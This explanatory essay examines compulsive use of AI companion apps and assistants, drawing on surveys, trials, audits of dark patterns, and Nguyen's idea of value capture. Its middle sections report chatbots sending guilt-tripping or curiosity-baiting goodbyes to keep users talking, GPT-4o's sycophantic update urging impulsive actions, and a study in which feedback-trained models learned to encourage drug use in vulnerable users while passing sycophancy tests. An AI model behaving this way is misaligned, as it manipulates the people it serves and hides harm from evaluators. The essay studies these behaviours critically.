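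Some users clearly disapprove of their own use, such as the teenagers and adults who describe on Reddit how they tried and failed to quit. Sharma and colleagues found similar behaviour among users of Claude, a general assistant. Some consulted it compulsively, even asking whether to shower or eat first, and kept returning after saying that they meant to act independently. Anthropic reports severe reliance of this sort in about one in 2,500 conversations and severe attachment in about one in 1,200. Both figures come from software that detected signs of dependence rather than regret, and plenty of the people who show those signs may be content.

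People who leave a companion may be rejecting it, or they may just have got bored. In *Living with AI Companions*, about a quarter of the people who answered the second survey had stopped. More intensive users were more likely to continue, but people who used chatbots mainly for companionship were about as likely to stop as everyone else. If using chatbots for companionship made them harder to quit, we would expect fewer of these users to stop. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest difference, though, and people stay for good reasons as well as bad ones. In the trial with Sam, very few students kept talking to the bot once they no longer had to.

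Anthropic came closer to asking people whether they use AI as they mean to when it surveyed about 2,000 Claude users for *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026). It found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their well-being than how much they used Claude. According to Huxiu's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, the researchers scored "intentionality", meaning whether people use AI deliberately and can control their use, and 73% scored at least 3.5 out of 5. More than a third said they sometimes used AI out of habit rather than need, and 69% thought they could easily go a day without it.

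People with higher intentionality scores also scored higher on all four of the study's measures of well-being, and the strongest link was with how they saw themselves (a correlation of 0.36). Hours of use, active days and the number of conversations showed no clear link with well-being, which supports the idea that heavy use is a poor proxy for a problem. But people who think well of themselves may also think well of their habits, so the influence could run in either direction. The intentionality score also combines having a purpose with being in control, so it may obscure cases like Piotr, the invented commuter who chats to ChatGPT when he thinks he should ring his brother. He can stop easily but doesn't approve of the habit. Like the deactivation trial, the study covered users of a general assistant, few of whom may treat it as a companion.

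### Users who defend their companions

When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, some of the users who complained were attached to the model. OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers.

Protest is better evidence of endorsement than heavy use is, because someone who opens an app at midnight may be acting on an urge they dislike. Users who campaign for the app to exist support it, much as Frankfurt's willing addict approves of his craving. Many of these users must also have known how their attachment would look to strangers, and they defended it anyway.

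However, these users were writing within days of losing GPT-4o. People who crave something will also demand it back, and few people reflect calmly in the week of a bereavement. Anyone privately relieved to see the model go had little reason to post. Many of the complaints also weren't about attachment. Dai and colleagues found emotional engagement in at least three in ten, and some of the other users may simply have wanted a working product back.

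The protests show that some people endorsed their attachment strongly enough to defend it in public. They don't show how many people did, or whether they would still do so a year later. It would be useful to know whether people who lost GPT-4o and moved to another model now think they lost a friend or needed a push to let go.

### Approval in the moment and signs of regret

Sharma and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that users' approval at the time can differ from their approval later, though this evidence is less direct than it first appears. They studied what they call disempowerment, in which a chatbot leads someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't truly their own, or act against their own values. In one example, a user asks what to text a romantic interest and gets a complete script, including emojis and how many hours to wait.

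For this analysis, the researchers used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. An automated classifier labelled conversations that had the potential for disempowerment and those that contained signs that it had occurred. The researchers then compared the share of positive ratings for these conversations with the average for all rated interactions.

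| | Potential for it | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| **False beliefs** | Above average | Above average |
| **Value judgements not the user's own** | Above average | Well below average |
| **Actions against the user's values** | Above average | Well below average |

People tended to like conversations that could lead them astray and to dislike those in which they had apparently acted on the advice and regretted it. Some who had sent a partner or relative messages drafted by Claude later wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

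But nobody rated the same conversation twice, and the two columns cover different conversations. The software found many of those in the right-hand column because the user had expressed regret, for example by telling Claude "you made me do stupid things", so it isn't surprising that these users clicked thumbs down. The ratings show that regret and approval both occur, but not how often one turns into the other. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, as Anthropic acknowledges in its summary.

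False beliefs are the exception in the table. Users who appeared to have adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed still rated those conversations favourably, and most still believed the theories. Their approval lasted because they remained mistaken. Someone who believes that their companion secretly loves them might endorse the relationship for years for the same reason, however often they were asked. That endorsement would not be informed, because informed reflection requires accurate beliefs as well as time away from the companion.

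### Why a simple yes or no can mislead

Stigma can make people understate how much they approve of their own companion use. A user who expects a researcher to disapprove may claim to regret a habit they are happy with.

Stigma might also help explain why few Character.AI users named companionship as their main reason for using it, even though many called the chatbot a friend or partner. Of those who chose another reason, 46.8% still described it in such terms. But this could also be because the survey allowed only one main reason, or because someone writing romantic fiction with a bot might call it a "boyfriend" only within the story. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some companion-like conversation is part of a story.

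Attachment, by contrast, inclines users to endorse their use of companions. People tend to defend those they love, and a companion that agrees with everything will agree when a user says the relationship is healthy. But attachment alone doesn't disqualify an endorsement. A man who has been happily married for thirty years is not a neutral judge of his marriage, yet he knows more about it than a neutral judge would. The worry is that attachment stops users from noticing harms they would otherwise care about, such as a friend who has stopped calling.

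People can also adjust what they want to what they can get. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. The standard illustration, from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they're too sour to want. A lonely man who has been rejected repeatedly may decide that people are exhausting and that he prefers his Replika. His approval could be sincere, stable and present even when he isn't chatting, and still be mostly a way of living with something he couldn't change.

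One test for such a preference is whether it survives when the options improve. Some teenagers on the Character.AI forum lost interest in their bots once they had friends or a partner, so their earlier preference seems to have depended on the lack of an alternative. This doesn't mean it was a mistake at the time. Maureen, the invented Replika user who is housebound, has adapted to real limits, and it would be odd to dismiss her approval because she would rather be able to go out. The objection is stronger when the companion helps to keep the alternatives out of reach, for example by filling the evenings in which the lonely man might have met someone.

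The answer also depends on when users are asked. The students felt better straight after talking to Sam, but after two weeks they were no less lonely than the diary writers. Dan, who deletes his app every Sunday, would condemn it that evening but might defend it two days later. A break also changes people's answers, sometimes after a delay. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the other group, but this difference appeared only two weeks after the break ended.

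They also reported using AI considerably less by then than the other group did, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups. Perhaps the people reporting less use had cut down on other assistants, or too few people shared records to reveal a change. Or perhaps, after reflecting, they reported how much they had resolved to use AI rather than how much they were using it.

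### Is approval without a measured benefit a mistake?

Suppose Maureen says that she keeps her Replika because it makes her less lonely. That is a causal claim, and the trial with Sam shows how easily someone could get this wrong. She would notice that she feels better after talking to her Replika each night, but she can't observe how lonely she would have been if she had spent those evenings differently. If she approves of using it only because she believes it reduces her loneliness, and it doesn't, then her approval isn't informed.

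If a companion takes up time a user would otherwise spend with people, she may also be giving up something she values more for something she merely enjoys. Both *Living with AI Companions* and the deactivation trial suggest that AI can displace time with people, though neither shows that companions do so to a large extent.

But people may approve of companions for reasons that have little to do with loneliness. Ines, who plays out detective stories on Character.AI, would be puzzled to hear that her hobby had failed to lower her score on the UCLA Loneliness Scale, since people don't expect a novel to do that. Temporary comfort also has value. If a conversation makes a bad night bearable, the person has got what they wanted, even if the next night is just as bad.

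Some users may benefit even when a trial finds no average effect. If a companion reduced loneliness by half a standard deviation for one user in ten and did nothing for the others, the average reduction would be 0.05 standard deviations, which a trial with 100 people in each group would almost certainly miss. The people who benefit most may also be those who seek out a companion and keep using it, and trials that give a chatbot to whoever signs up underrepresent them. But a trial could also miss equally large harms to some users.

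The second case seems stronger to me than the first, at least for now. The trials give reason to doubt users who say a companion has cured their loneliness, but not users who say they enjoy it, know roughly what they give up for it and want to continue. Evidence of harm would be a better reason for doubt than a lack of evidence of benefit, but the harms measured so far are small on average.

Maureen could learn more about her own case by phoning friends in the evenings for two weeks instead, and then deciding. But she has tried to cut down three times and failed. Her approval may still be right, but compulsion makes it harder for her to try the alternative and find out.

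## Which design choices prolong use, and why do companies make them?

Chatbots can keep people talking in many ways, from constant agreement to rewards for daily visits. Researchers have described these features in detail but have tested only a few for their effect on use. The best experiments look at how chatbots respond when users say goodbye. In one, a single teasing reply kept people in the chat about 80 seconds longer than a polite farewell did. Some companies have openly aimed for more engagement, but training a chatbot on users' reactions can also make it clingy or flattering without anyone planning it.

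### Features that keep people talking

A "dark pattern" is an interface design that steers people towards what suits the company, against their own interests. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, count such patterns whether or not the designer meant any harm. In November 2025 they tested five popular companion apps (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi). A researcher followed a script in each app, from signing up to cancelling a subscription, and the team annotated the recordings and found 276 dark patterns. Many promote subscriptions, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X", and the annotators sometimes disagreed about whether something was a dark pattern or ordinary marketing. A short walk-through also can't show how the features affect someone who uses the app for months.

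Constant agreement is probably the most widespread feature that could prolong use, since both general assistants and companion apps have it. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, draws on interviews with people in romantic relationships with AI, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and test conversations on Character.AI. One woman told her AI boyfriend that she gives up on things easily. It replied that giving up was a way of taking responsibility for herself, and she came to see backing down as smart. Among the self-described addicts studied by Shen and colleagues, 13 of those attached to a companion blamed its agreeableness. Agreement may also make alternatives to the AI less appealing. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* describes research by Cheng and colleagues in which an AI that fully affirmed users' opinions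 raised their trust in it and made them less willing to repair their relationships with other people.

Companions also act as if they need the user. One of the people Hiniker and colleagues interviewed had a companion that would write "Don't abandon me" in the middle of a cheerful conversation. She sometimes had the app generate a different reply, but felt bad about ignoring what the character had told her. Other users described companions that accused them of not really loving them. One complained that these arguments quickly used up her free messages, after which she had to pay. Such messages could strengthen the sense of duty that keeps some people with a companion they no longer crave.

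Some apps message the user first. Linky sent Rauh and colleagues dozens of notifications a day, mostly sexually suggestive, and turning them off required changing at least four settings on two screens. The researchers stopped using each app for 4 hours and then for 25 hours to see what it would send. Even the apps without a daily reward encouraged regular visits, for example through messages in which the character expressed worry about the user's absence.

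Customisation works differently, because it gives users more of what they came for. Of the people in Shen and colleagues' study who were absorbed in roleplay, 22 blamed being able to tailor characters and scenarios, and six blamed being able to run several chats at once. Some posted screenshots of parallel conversations with different versions of the same character. Users can restart or branch a story whenever it gets dull, so it doesn't have to end as a novel does. Calling customisation a dark pattern on its own would be harsh. It is presumably also why Ines, the invented user who plays out detective stories, likes Character.AI.

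Some companion apps borrow levels, streaks and virtual money from video games. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) shows a Replika screen that offers a reward for logging in every day for a week. Users can spend what they earn on clothes for the character, furniture for its room or changes to its personality. Replika, Linky and Paradot assign a level to the user's relationship with a character, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". Paradot also awards "relationship points". Linky adds slot-machine games and puts its daily reward on the subscription page, so anyone collecting it also sees the prices. These scores may change what users care about as well as how often they log in, which is the worry behind value capture. These features aren't essential to a companion app, since Nomi has no levels, games or shop.

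General assistants more often prolong a conversation by offering to do something else. Hiniker and colleagues describe a common loop in which ChatGPT and Claude praise the request, answer it, and then suggest a next step, such as more ways to cook potatoes. Joshi and colleagues give an example of ChatGPT withholding a piece of information and ending with "If you want, I'll tell you what it is". They compare this with infinite scrolling on social media. Offering more help is often useful, but holding back part of the answer is harder to justify.

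Finally, some products make leaving unpleasant. When users try to delete a Character.AI account, a pop-up warns that they will lose everything, including "the love that we shared", according to Shen and colleagues. Much of the warning is fair, since users do lose their chats and can't undo the deletion. But the "we", to which one user objected, is manipulative because it presents closing an account as a break-up. When Rauh and colleagues told each companion that they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character begged them not to go and Replika's asked why they wanted to cancel. HiWaifu's character made them feel slightly guilty but then walked away.

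### What happens when users say goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) is the most thorough study of any of these features. The researchers focused on goodbyes because a person who says goodbye has clearly decided to leave. In a preliminary study, they searched old conversations for phrases such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". Users said goodbye in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those in two newer datasets. In long conversations, the share could exceed half.

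They then audited six companion apps, collecting 200 replies to goodbyes from each. To simulate users, the language model GPT-4o wrote four messages to the companion, and the researchers then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative. The share of manipulative replies was 59.0% for PolyBuzz, 57.0% for Talkie, 31.0% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI, 13.5% for Chai and zero for Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

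The study's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish. Across all six apps, the rate is 374 out of 1,200, or 31%. Both figures count each app equally, regardless of how many people use it, so neither is a market average. Most sessions end without a goodbye. If users of these apps said goodbye as often as people in the preliminary study, they would get a manipulative reply in 4% to 9% of conversations.

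De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the replies work by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Participants then sent a goodbye and got either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies based on the audit. They could leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes, and didn't know beforehand that they would receive a small payment for any extra time. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

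| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral farewell | None | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint at something the user will miss ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical restraint (the character grabs the user's arm) | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
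| Pressure to answer ("You're just going to leave?") | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complaint about leaving early ("You're leaving already?") | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claim of neglect ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

All five replies kept people longer than the polite farewell did. The researchers' claim that manipulation can increase engagement "up to 14×" applies only to the number of messages. Time in the chat rose at most about sixfold, from a very low base. People varied a lot around these averages, with some leaving almost immediately and others staying for minutes.

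People seem to have stayed partly out of curiosity, not enjoyment. After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and keen to continue they had felt when they read the reply. Curiosity helped to explain why the hint kept people longer. Anger was linked to more messages and words after all five replies, but not to more time, which fits people writing a quick retort. Guilt and enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed longer or wrote more. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 and left expected enjoyment unchanged. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

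De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In 75.4% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. People were often polite (42.8%), even to a character that had just grabbed them by the arm. One participant reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough". Everyone in the sample who had received the hint showed curiosity, and hardly any objected to it.

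The evidence about why people stayed is weaker than the evidence about how long they stayed. The researchers could randomly assign the replies but not the feelings, which participants rated only after they had finished chatting. Someone who stayed for five minutes might decide afterwards that they had been curious. Participants had also known the character for only fifteen minutes, which left little time for guilt to develop, and someone who has used Replika for three years might react very differently to "I need you".

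The experiment shows that a chatbot can extend a session beyond the point at which someone meant to stop, and sessions that regularly overrun are one sign of compulsion. But staying 80 seconds longer isn't compulsive use, and the experiment can't show whether a person who gets such replies every night finds it harder to cut back. The result also helps explain why longer use is poor evidence that people like a product. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are bad at recognizing the hint as manipulation. The hint was the most effective reply in the table, and it didn't make people more inclined to quit the app.

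### How training can produce clinginess

A chatbot may produce such replies even if the company never asked for them. Developers often score a chatbot's replies with a number called a reward, then train it to make high-scoring replies more likely. If the reward is based on users' clicks or other behaviour, the chatbot will tend towards whatever produces that behaviour, including things its developers never considered.

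Chai Research, which runs the Chai app, provides an early and unusually open example. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to build chatbots that would keep people talking and bring them back. Paying people to rate replies was slow, so the researchers labelled replies using users' behaviour. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote another message after it, and as not engaging if the conversation ended there. They also tried labels based on star ratings and on whether users had asked for a different reply.

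From these labels they trained a second, smaller model, the reward model, to estimate how engaging a new reply would be:

R(reply) = probability that the reply is engaging, given the conversation so far

The chatbot then wrote several candidate replies, four in some of the tests, and the app showed the user the one with the highest R. The chatbot itself didn't change. In live tests this lengthened the average conversation by up to 70%. The share of new users who were still coming back rose by more than 30%, which would mean 13 people in 100 instead of 10 if the starting rate had been 10%. (Chai published only the relative increases.)

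The simplest label could reward a chatbot for delaying goodbyes. If a user writes that she is going to bed, and she leaves after the chatbot answers "Sleep well", that reply scores 0. If it answers that it has a secret to tell her and she asks what it is, the reply scores 1. After enough conversations, the reward model should learn to give replies like the second one higher scores, although nobody at the company has written a rule about goodbyes. This is an inference from the labelling rule, as Irvine and colleagues didn't examine goodbyes. Two years later, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five commercial apps in the audit. Perhaps the company had changed its methods by then, or perhaps the effect is weaker in practice than in theory.

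Training a chatbot on user ratings can also teach it to give harmful advice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user told a therapist chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use, and gave a thumbs up if the chatbot supported the idea. The model gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging the drug use.

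The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users reward bad advice, and gave those users background details hinting that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give these users bad advice and to treat the others properly. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original. Extra safety training helped only a little, and filtering the training data with an AI judge sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Real users are less predictable than simulated ones, and a real chatbot may get fewer clues about who is vulnerable. But the experiment shows that a company could see no problem with its average user and still have trained a chatbot that harms a small group.

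In a milder case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and soon withdrew it for being too flattering. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* quotes OpenAI's admission that the model had also been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" in ways the company didn't intend. Citing OpenAI's later analysis, the paper adds that optimising for engagement can make sycophancy worse.

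Companies also tend to collect ratings early, which can mislead them even when no user is vulnerable. In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm chatbots lost most of their early advantage over cold ones within a month, so a company that relied on first impressions would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. The researchers conclude that the short-term preferences typically used in training overstate how much people will later approve of a relationship-seeking chatbot.

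### Are chatbots becoming warmer?

General-purpose models became warmer between 2023 and 2025. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 leading models released in those years and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking behaviour. Scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year (95% interval 0.69 to 1.21).

The median model released in 2025 scored 0.28 on the trial's warmth scale. Participants most liked a warmth of about 0.5, so a company that simply followed its users' preferences would have had reason to make its next model a little warmer.

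The trend fits the idea that training on approval makes chatbots friendlier, but doesn't test that idea. Newer models also write more naturally, and GPT-4.1 may have scored some of that fluency as warmth. Companies may also have deliberately chosen a friendlier style because users asked for it. The analysis covered general models rather than companion apps, and it stops in 2025. Companies have since had reason to be more cautious because of lawsuits and the GPT-4o episode.

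### What companies intended

Evidence that a feature prolongs use does not show that the company intended it to. The effect of companions' replies to goodbyes is well documented, but the intent behind them is mostly a guess. De Freitas and colleagues note that the apps have a motive to keep people using them because they earn money from adverts, subscriptions and add-ons. However, the characters they tested on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI were popular ones from libraries to which users contribute. A possessive boyfriend character who grabs someone's arm may therefore reflect his author's intent rather than the company's.

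Flourish showed no manipulative goodbyes, which is some evidence that companies have a choice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that such manipulation is a design choice rather than an unavoidable feature of companionship. Joshi and colleagues argue similarly from differences between platforms, but accept that the behaviour can emerge from a model without any designer wanting to deceive. A company that can avoid clingy goodbyes and doesn't is in some sense responsible for them, though it may have been careless rather than deliberately manipulative.

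Fixed features are better evidence of a company's intent than generated replies. Somebody at Character.AI must have written or approved the message about "the love that we shared", and somebody at Replika chose to reward people for using the app seven days in a row. Chai's paper is even clearer evidence, because the company's researchers say their goals are engagement and retention. They also assumed, reasonably in 2023, that people talk for longer because they are enjoying themselves, but the later experiments on goodbyes call that into question.

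Business Insider reported in July 2025 that contractors for Meta were training customisable chatbots to message users first, and that the project's guidelines listed better retention as one of its aims. The chatbots were to write only to people who had recently sent them several messages, and to stop if they got no answer. This stated aim is direct evidence that Meta wanted to bring people back, but the limits suggest that it also wanted to avoid pestering them.

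The New York Times reported in November 2025 that OpenAI employees who checked the tone of the GPT-4o update before its release thought it did too much to validate users and prolong conversations. The company released it anyway, in part because test users had preferred it and were more likely to return each day. The newspaper also reported that the head of ChatGPT later set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of 2025. In this account, the company put a usage measure ahead of its employees' concerns, but nobody planned to make people dependent.

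For cases like this, *Engagement-Optimized Care* proposes asking whether companies recognise these tendencies as foreseeable and reduce them even if this lowers engagement, which is a more useful test than intent. By that standard, ignorance was a fair excuse for Chai in 2023 but is a poor one now. Dongwook Yoon, one of the researchers on the Reddit study of addiction, goes further in UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, blaming deliberate decisions by some companies for keeping users online regardless of their health. The deletion message supports his claim, but most of the features his team catalogued, such as customisation and instant replies, have obvious innocent purposes. Joshi and colleagues looked for a wide range of abuses and found no evidence that companies target users with adverts or offers at their most vulnerable moments.

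### The companies' side

Companies don't always profit when people talk for longer. A flat monthly subscription brings in the same money whether someone chats for ten minutes a day or five hours, but five hours costs the company far more in computing. The company earns more when subscribers renew, so it still has a reason to encourage attachment, but less reason to encourage long sessions. With adverts and virtual currency, revenue rises directly with use. Three of the apps in the farewell audit carried adverts. Two of them, PolyBuzz and Talkie, had the highest rates of manipulation, but the third, Chai, had a lower rate than either Replika or Character.AI, which carried none. Five apps are too few to show that the business model explains the difference.

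Manipulation can also drive customers away. People who read the clingiest replies were much more inclined to quit the imaginary app and to warn others about it. A company that studied this carefully would drop the pleading and the arm-grabbing. But it would have no such reason to drop the hint, which worked best and lost no goodwill.

Users also want warmth, as the protests over GPT-4o showed. A company that made its companion brisk and distant would take away something many users value, including some who, on reflection, approve of their use. But user demand justifies warmth better than it justifies streaks or pop-ups about lost love, which presumably few users asked for.

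### Do the safeguards work?

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it judges ChatGPT less by time spent than by whether people leave having done what they came for. It said it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Compulsive users also return daily, so frequent returns don't show whether someone finds the product useful or uses it compulsively. OpenAI has since added tests for emotional reliance to its safety checks.

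At the same time, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Joshi and colleagues criticise the design because the option to "keep chatting" is a large black button, while the option to leave is a line of plain text that reads "This was helpful", which doesn't make clear that it ends the chat. The reminder may still help someone who has lost track of time. It would probably do little for Dan, the invented user who reinstalls his companion app every Tuesday, because he already knows how he is spending his evening.

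Researchers disagree about another kind of reminder, in which the chatbot states that it isn't human. Karen Shen, who led the Reddit study, told UBC that some users don't realise this, and her team thinks such reminders could help. Michal Luria, who co-wrote *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, told Karpas that very few users are confused, and that knowing the truth doesn't stop people from responding socially. Luria's view fits the farewell experiments better, because participants knew that Jessie was a chatbot and many were still too polite to leave the conversation.

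Character.AI set the strictest limit for minors in November 2025, when it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. This should reduce teenagers' use of Character.AI if its age checks work, but what they do instead matters more. Some of the teenagers who wrote about overuse on Reddit left when content filters made the bots dull, which suggests that restrictions can break a habit. Others could lie about their age or move to an app with fewer rules, and Character.AI's own figures wouldn't show it.

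Anthropic's commitment is the closest to endorsed use. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic writes that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. We go back to such a person because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled. The company accepts forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should give it while also caring whether the person has other support. Anthropic uses the document in training, so it is more than a public promise, but it doesn't show how Claude behaves after many conversations with a lonely user.

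Companies have published little evidence that any of these measures reduces compulsive use. Shen told UBC that recent guardrails are a step in the right direction but "not enough", which is a reasonable judgement rather than a measured result. Companies already run experiments to see what brings people back, and they could fairly easily use the same kind of experiment to test these measures. For example, a company could ask willing users how long they mean to chat, randomly give half of them a break reminder with two equally prominent buttons, and compare how often people in each group chat for longer than they planned. The same method would work for goodbyes, streaks and follow-up questions.

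## Is compulsive companion use a form of value capture?

Compulsive companion use is mostly not value capture. A compulsive user fails to act on what they value, whereas value capture changes what a person values, and either can happen without the other. Value capture fits a smaller group of companion users, mainly those who come to care about an app's score, and it may also fit some of the companies that make companions. The difference matters for measurement because a captured user will probably say, sincerely, that they approve of their use.

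Philosophers seem to have published little or nothing that applies Nguyen's idea of value capture directly to AI companions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, but it is about AI and institutions in general. Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) restates the idea for general readers, and an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible, also called *The Score*, retells some of its examples, such as step counts and the language app Duolingo. Anyone asking whether companion users are captured therefore has to work from Nguyen's definition, without data on how many people fit it.

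### Nguyen's conditions

Nguyen sets three conditions for value capture. First, a person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, their surroundings present an explicit expression of some value, typically simplified, standardised or turned into a number. Third, the unmodified expression comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life.

Value capture can also happen while a person's values are still forming. A fifteen-year-old who hasn't yet worked out what she wants from friendship could adopt a ready-made answer from an app. Nguyen counts such shortcuts as value capture, even though they don't replace an existing value.

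The word "unmodified" means that most ordinary influence doesn't count as value capture. A friend taught Nguyen to hear what was thrilling in live jazz, and Nguyen then slowly found out what moved him in the music. He wasn't captured, because he adapted the value he got from his friend to himself.

A proxy that the person keeps under control doesn't count either, because it doesn't dominate. Nguyen imagines someone who wants to work on immigration reform and pays attention to law school rankings because a well-known school would give her influence. She would still choose a lower-ranked school if it taught activism better. Nguyen would call an applicant captured if their goal were simply to get into the highest-ranked school possible.

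Nguyen also distinguishes two forms of value capture. In wholesale capture, people change how they describe their values. Somebody who took up a career for joy now says it is about money. In application capture, people describe their values as they always did but judge their success by an outside standard. An academic may still say she cares about truth and wisdom, yet decide whether an article was any good by looking up its citations. If she then writes more articles like the ones that got cited, citation counts are determining what she researches. She might not notice, because she still describes her values the same way.

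Value capture can happen without people noticing. Nguyen has heard from many who put on a FitBit to become healthier or happier and realised years later that they had forgotten that goal. It happened to him too. According to 99% Invisible, nobody told him to care about the rankings of philosophy journals, but everyone around him talked in those terms. He soon assumed that success meant climbing the rankings, and he ended up bored with a subject he had loved.

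### Why consent isn't enough

Many people buy a FitBit because they hope its numbers will change what they care about. Nguyen still calls the result value capture, because he objects to the kind of value people end up with, whether or not they chose it freely.

Nguyen's argument draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who holds that people discover what to care about by trying out goals and noticing how life goes while they pursue them. Interest and contentment suggest a goal fits, while boredom and dread suggest it doesn't. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He switched to looking for elegant climbs he could do with control, and started coming home rested. A captured person no longer makes such adjustments. They can accept or reject the FitBit's way of counting steps but can't alter it, much as people can only accept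 or decline a software licence.

In an interview for Dialectic's *C. Thi Nguyen* (2026), Nguyen says that people who embrace a simplified value freely and enthusiastically are among the most worrying cases. But he doesn't think value capture is always a bad trade-off. A shared, precise target is worth having for carbon emissions or vaccination rates, where millions of people must coordinate. He finds it much harder to see the benefit of everyone sharing one standard for fitness, music or family life. The same is surely true of friendship.

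### Four users

Dan, the invented user who deletes his companion app every Sunday, isn't captured. He still judges his week by whether he saw his friends, and he hasn't adopted any standard from the app. (He could become captured while trying to quit. If he started to judge his evenings by screen time alone, he would mark down an hour's video call with his brother along with an hour on the app. Nguyen tells Dialectic that screen time is a lousy category for this reason, since it lumps his child's coding in Minecraft together with the worst YouTube videos.)

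The clearest candidate for value capture would be someone like Leah, another invented example. She downloaded a companion app after moving to a new city because she wanted somebody to talk to. The app gives each relationship a level, as several real apps do. At first she hardly noticed the level. A year later, she leaves dinners early to collect the daily reward, and she has dropped the long, rambling conversations she used to enjoy because short ones raise the level faster.

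Leah's case meets all of Nguyen's conditions. She arrived with a rich, rather vague wish for company, the app offered a number to measure it, and she adopted that number unchanged. In the published version of his paper, Nguyen fears that Twitter's likes will replace goals such as understanding and connection in much the same way. If Leah says the point is to reach level 50, the capture is wholesale. If she says she wants closeness but checks the level to find out how close she and her companion are, it is application capture.

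If Leah chased the level for an hour because it was fun, and forgot about it over dinner, she would just be playing a game. In unSILOed's *Episode 634*, Nguyen discusses the "magic circle", the historian Johan Huizinga's term for the temporary space of a game, in which actions take on new meanings and little is at stake outside. People can strive fiercely inside the circle without being captured. Companion apps make this boundary hard to keep, because the score is presented as a measure of a relationship that the user may also take seriously. *Gamifying intimacy*, a study of the companion platform XingYe, finds that the platform blurs fiction with lived experience and treats emotional bonds as both labour and leisure.

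No one knows how many real users resemble Leah. Researchers have catalogued the levels and points but don't seem to have asked users whether they judge their relationships by these measures.

Tom's case is more doubtful. His companion agrees with nearly everything he says. After some months he finds his oldest friend difficult because she argues with him, and he decides that she isn't very supportive. Nguyen describes a similar mismatch between a value and its setting. Improvising comedians follow the rule "Yes, and", accepting every suggestion and building on it. The rule works well on stage, but Nguyen asks readers to imagine analytic philosophers trying to live by it. Tom in effect now expects his friend to follow the same rule, although their friendship used to depend on candour.

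Others have worried about people like Tom. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that frictionless relationships with AI could weaken people's ability to handle compromise and conflict. Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab argues in the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *Our Chatbot Friends and Lovers* (2026) that chatbots which never push back are dangerous. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions. This doesn't necessarily mean that their values had changed, because people can value something as much as ever and still enjoy it less after getting used to something more pleasant.

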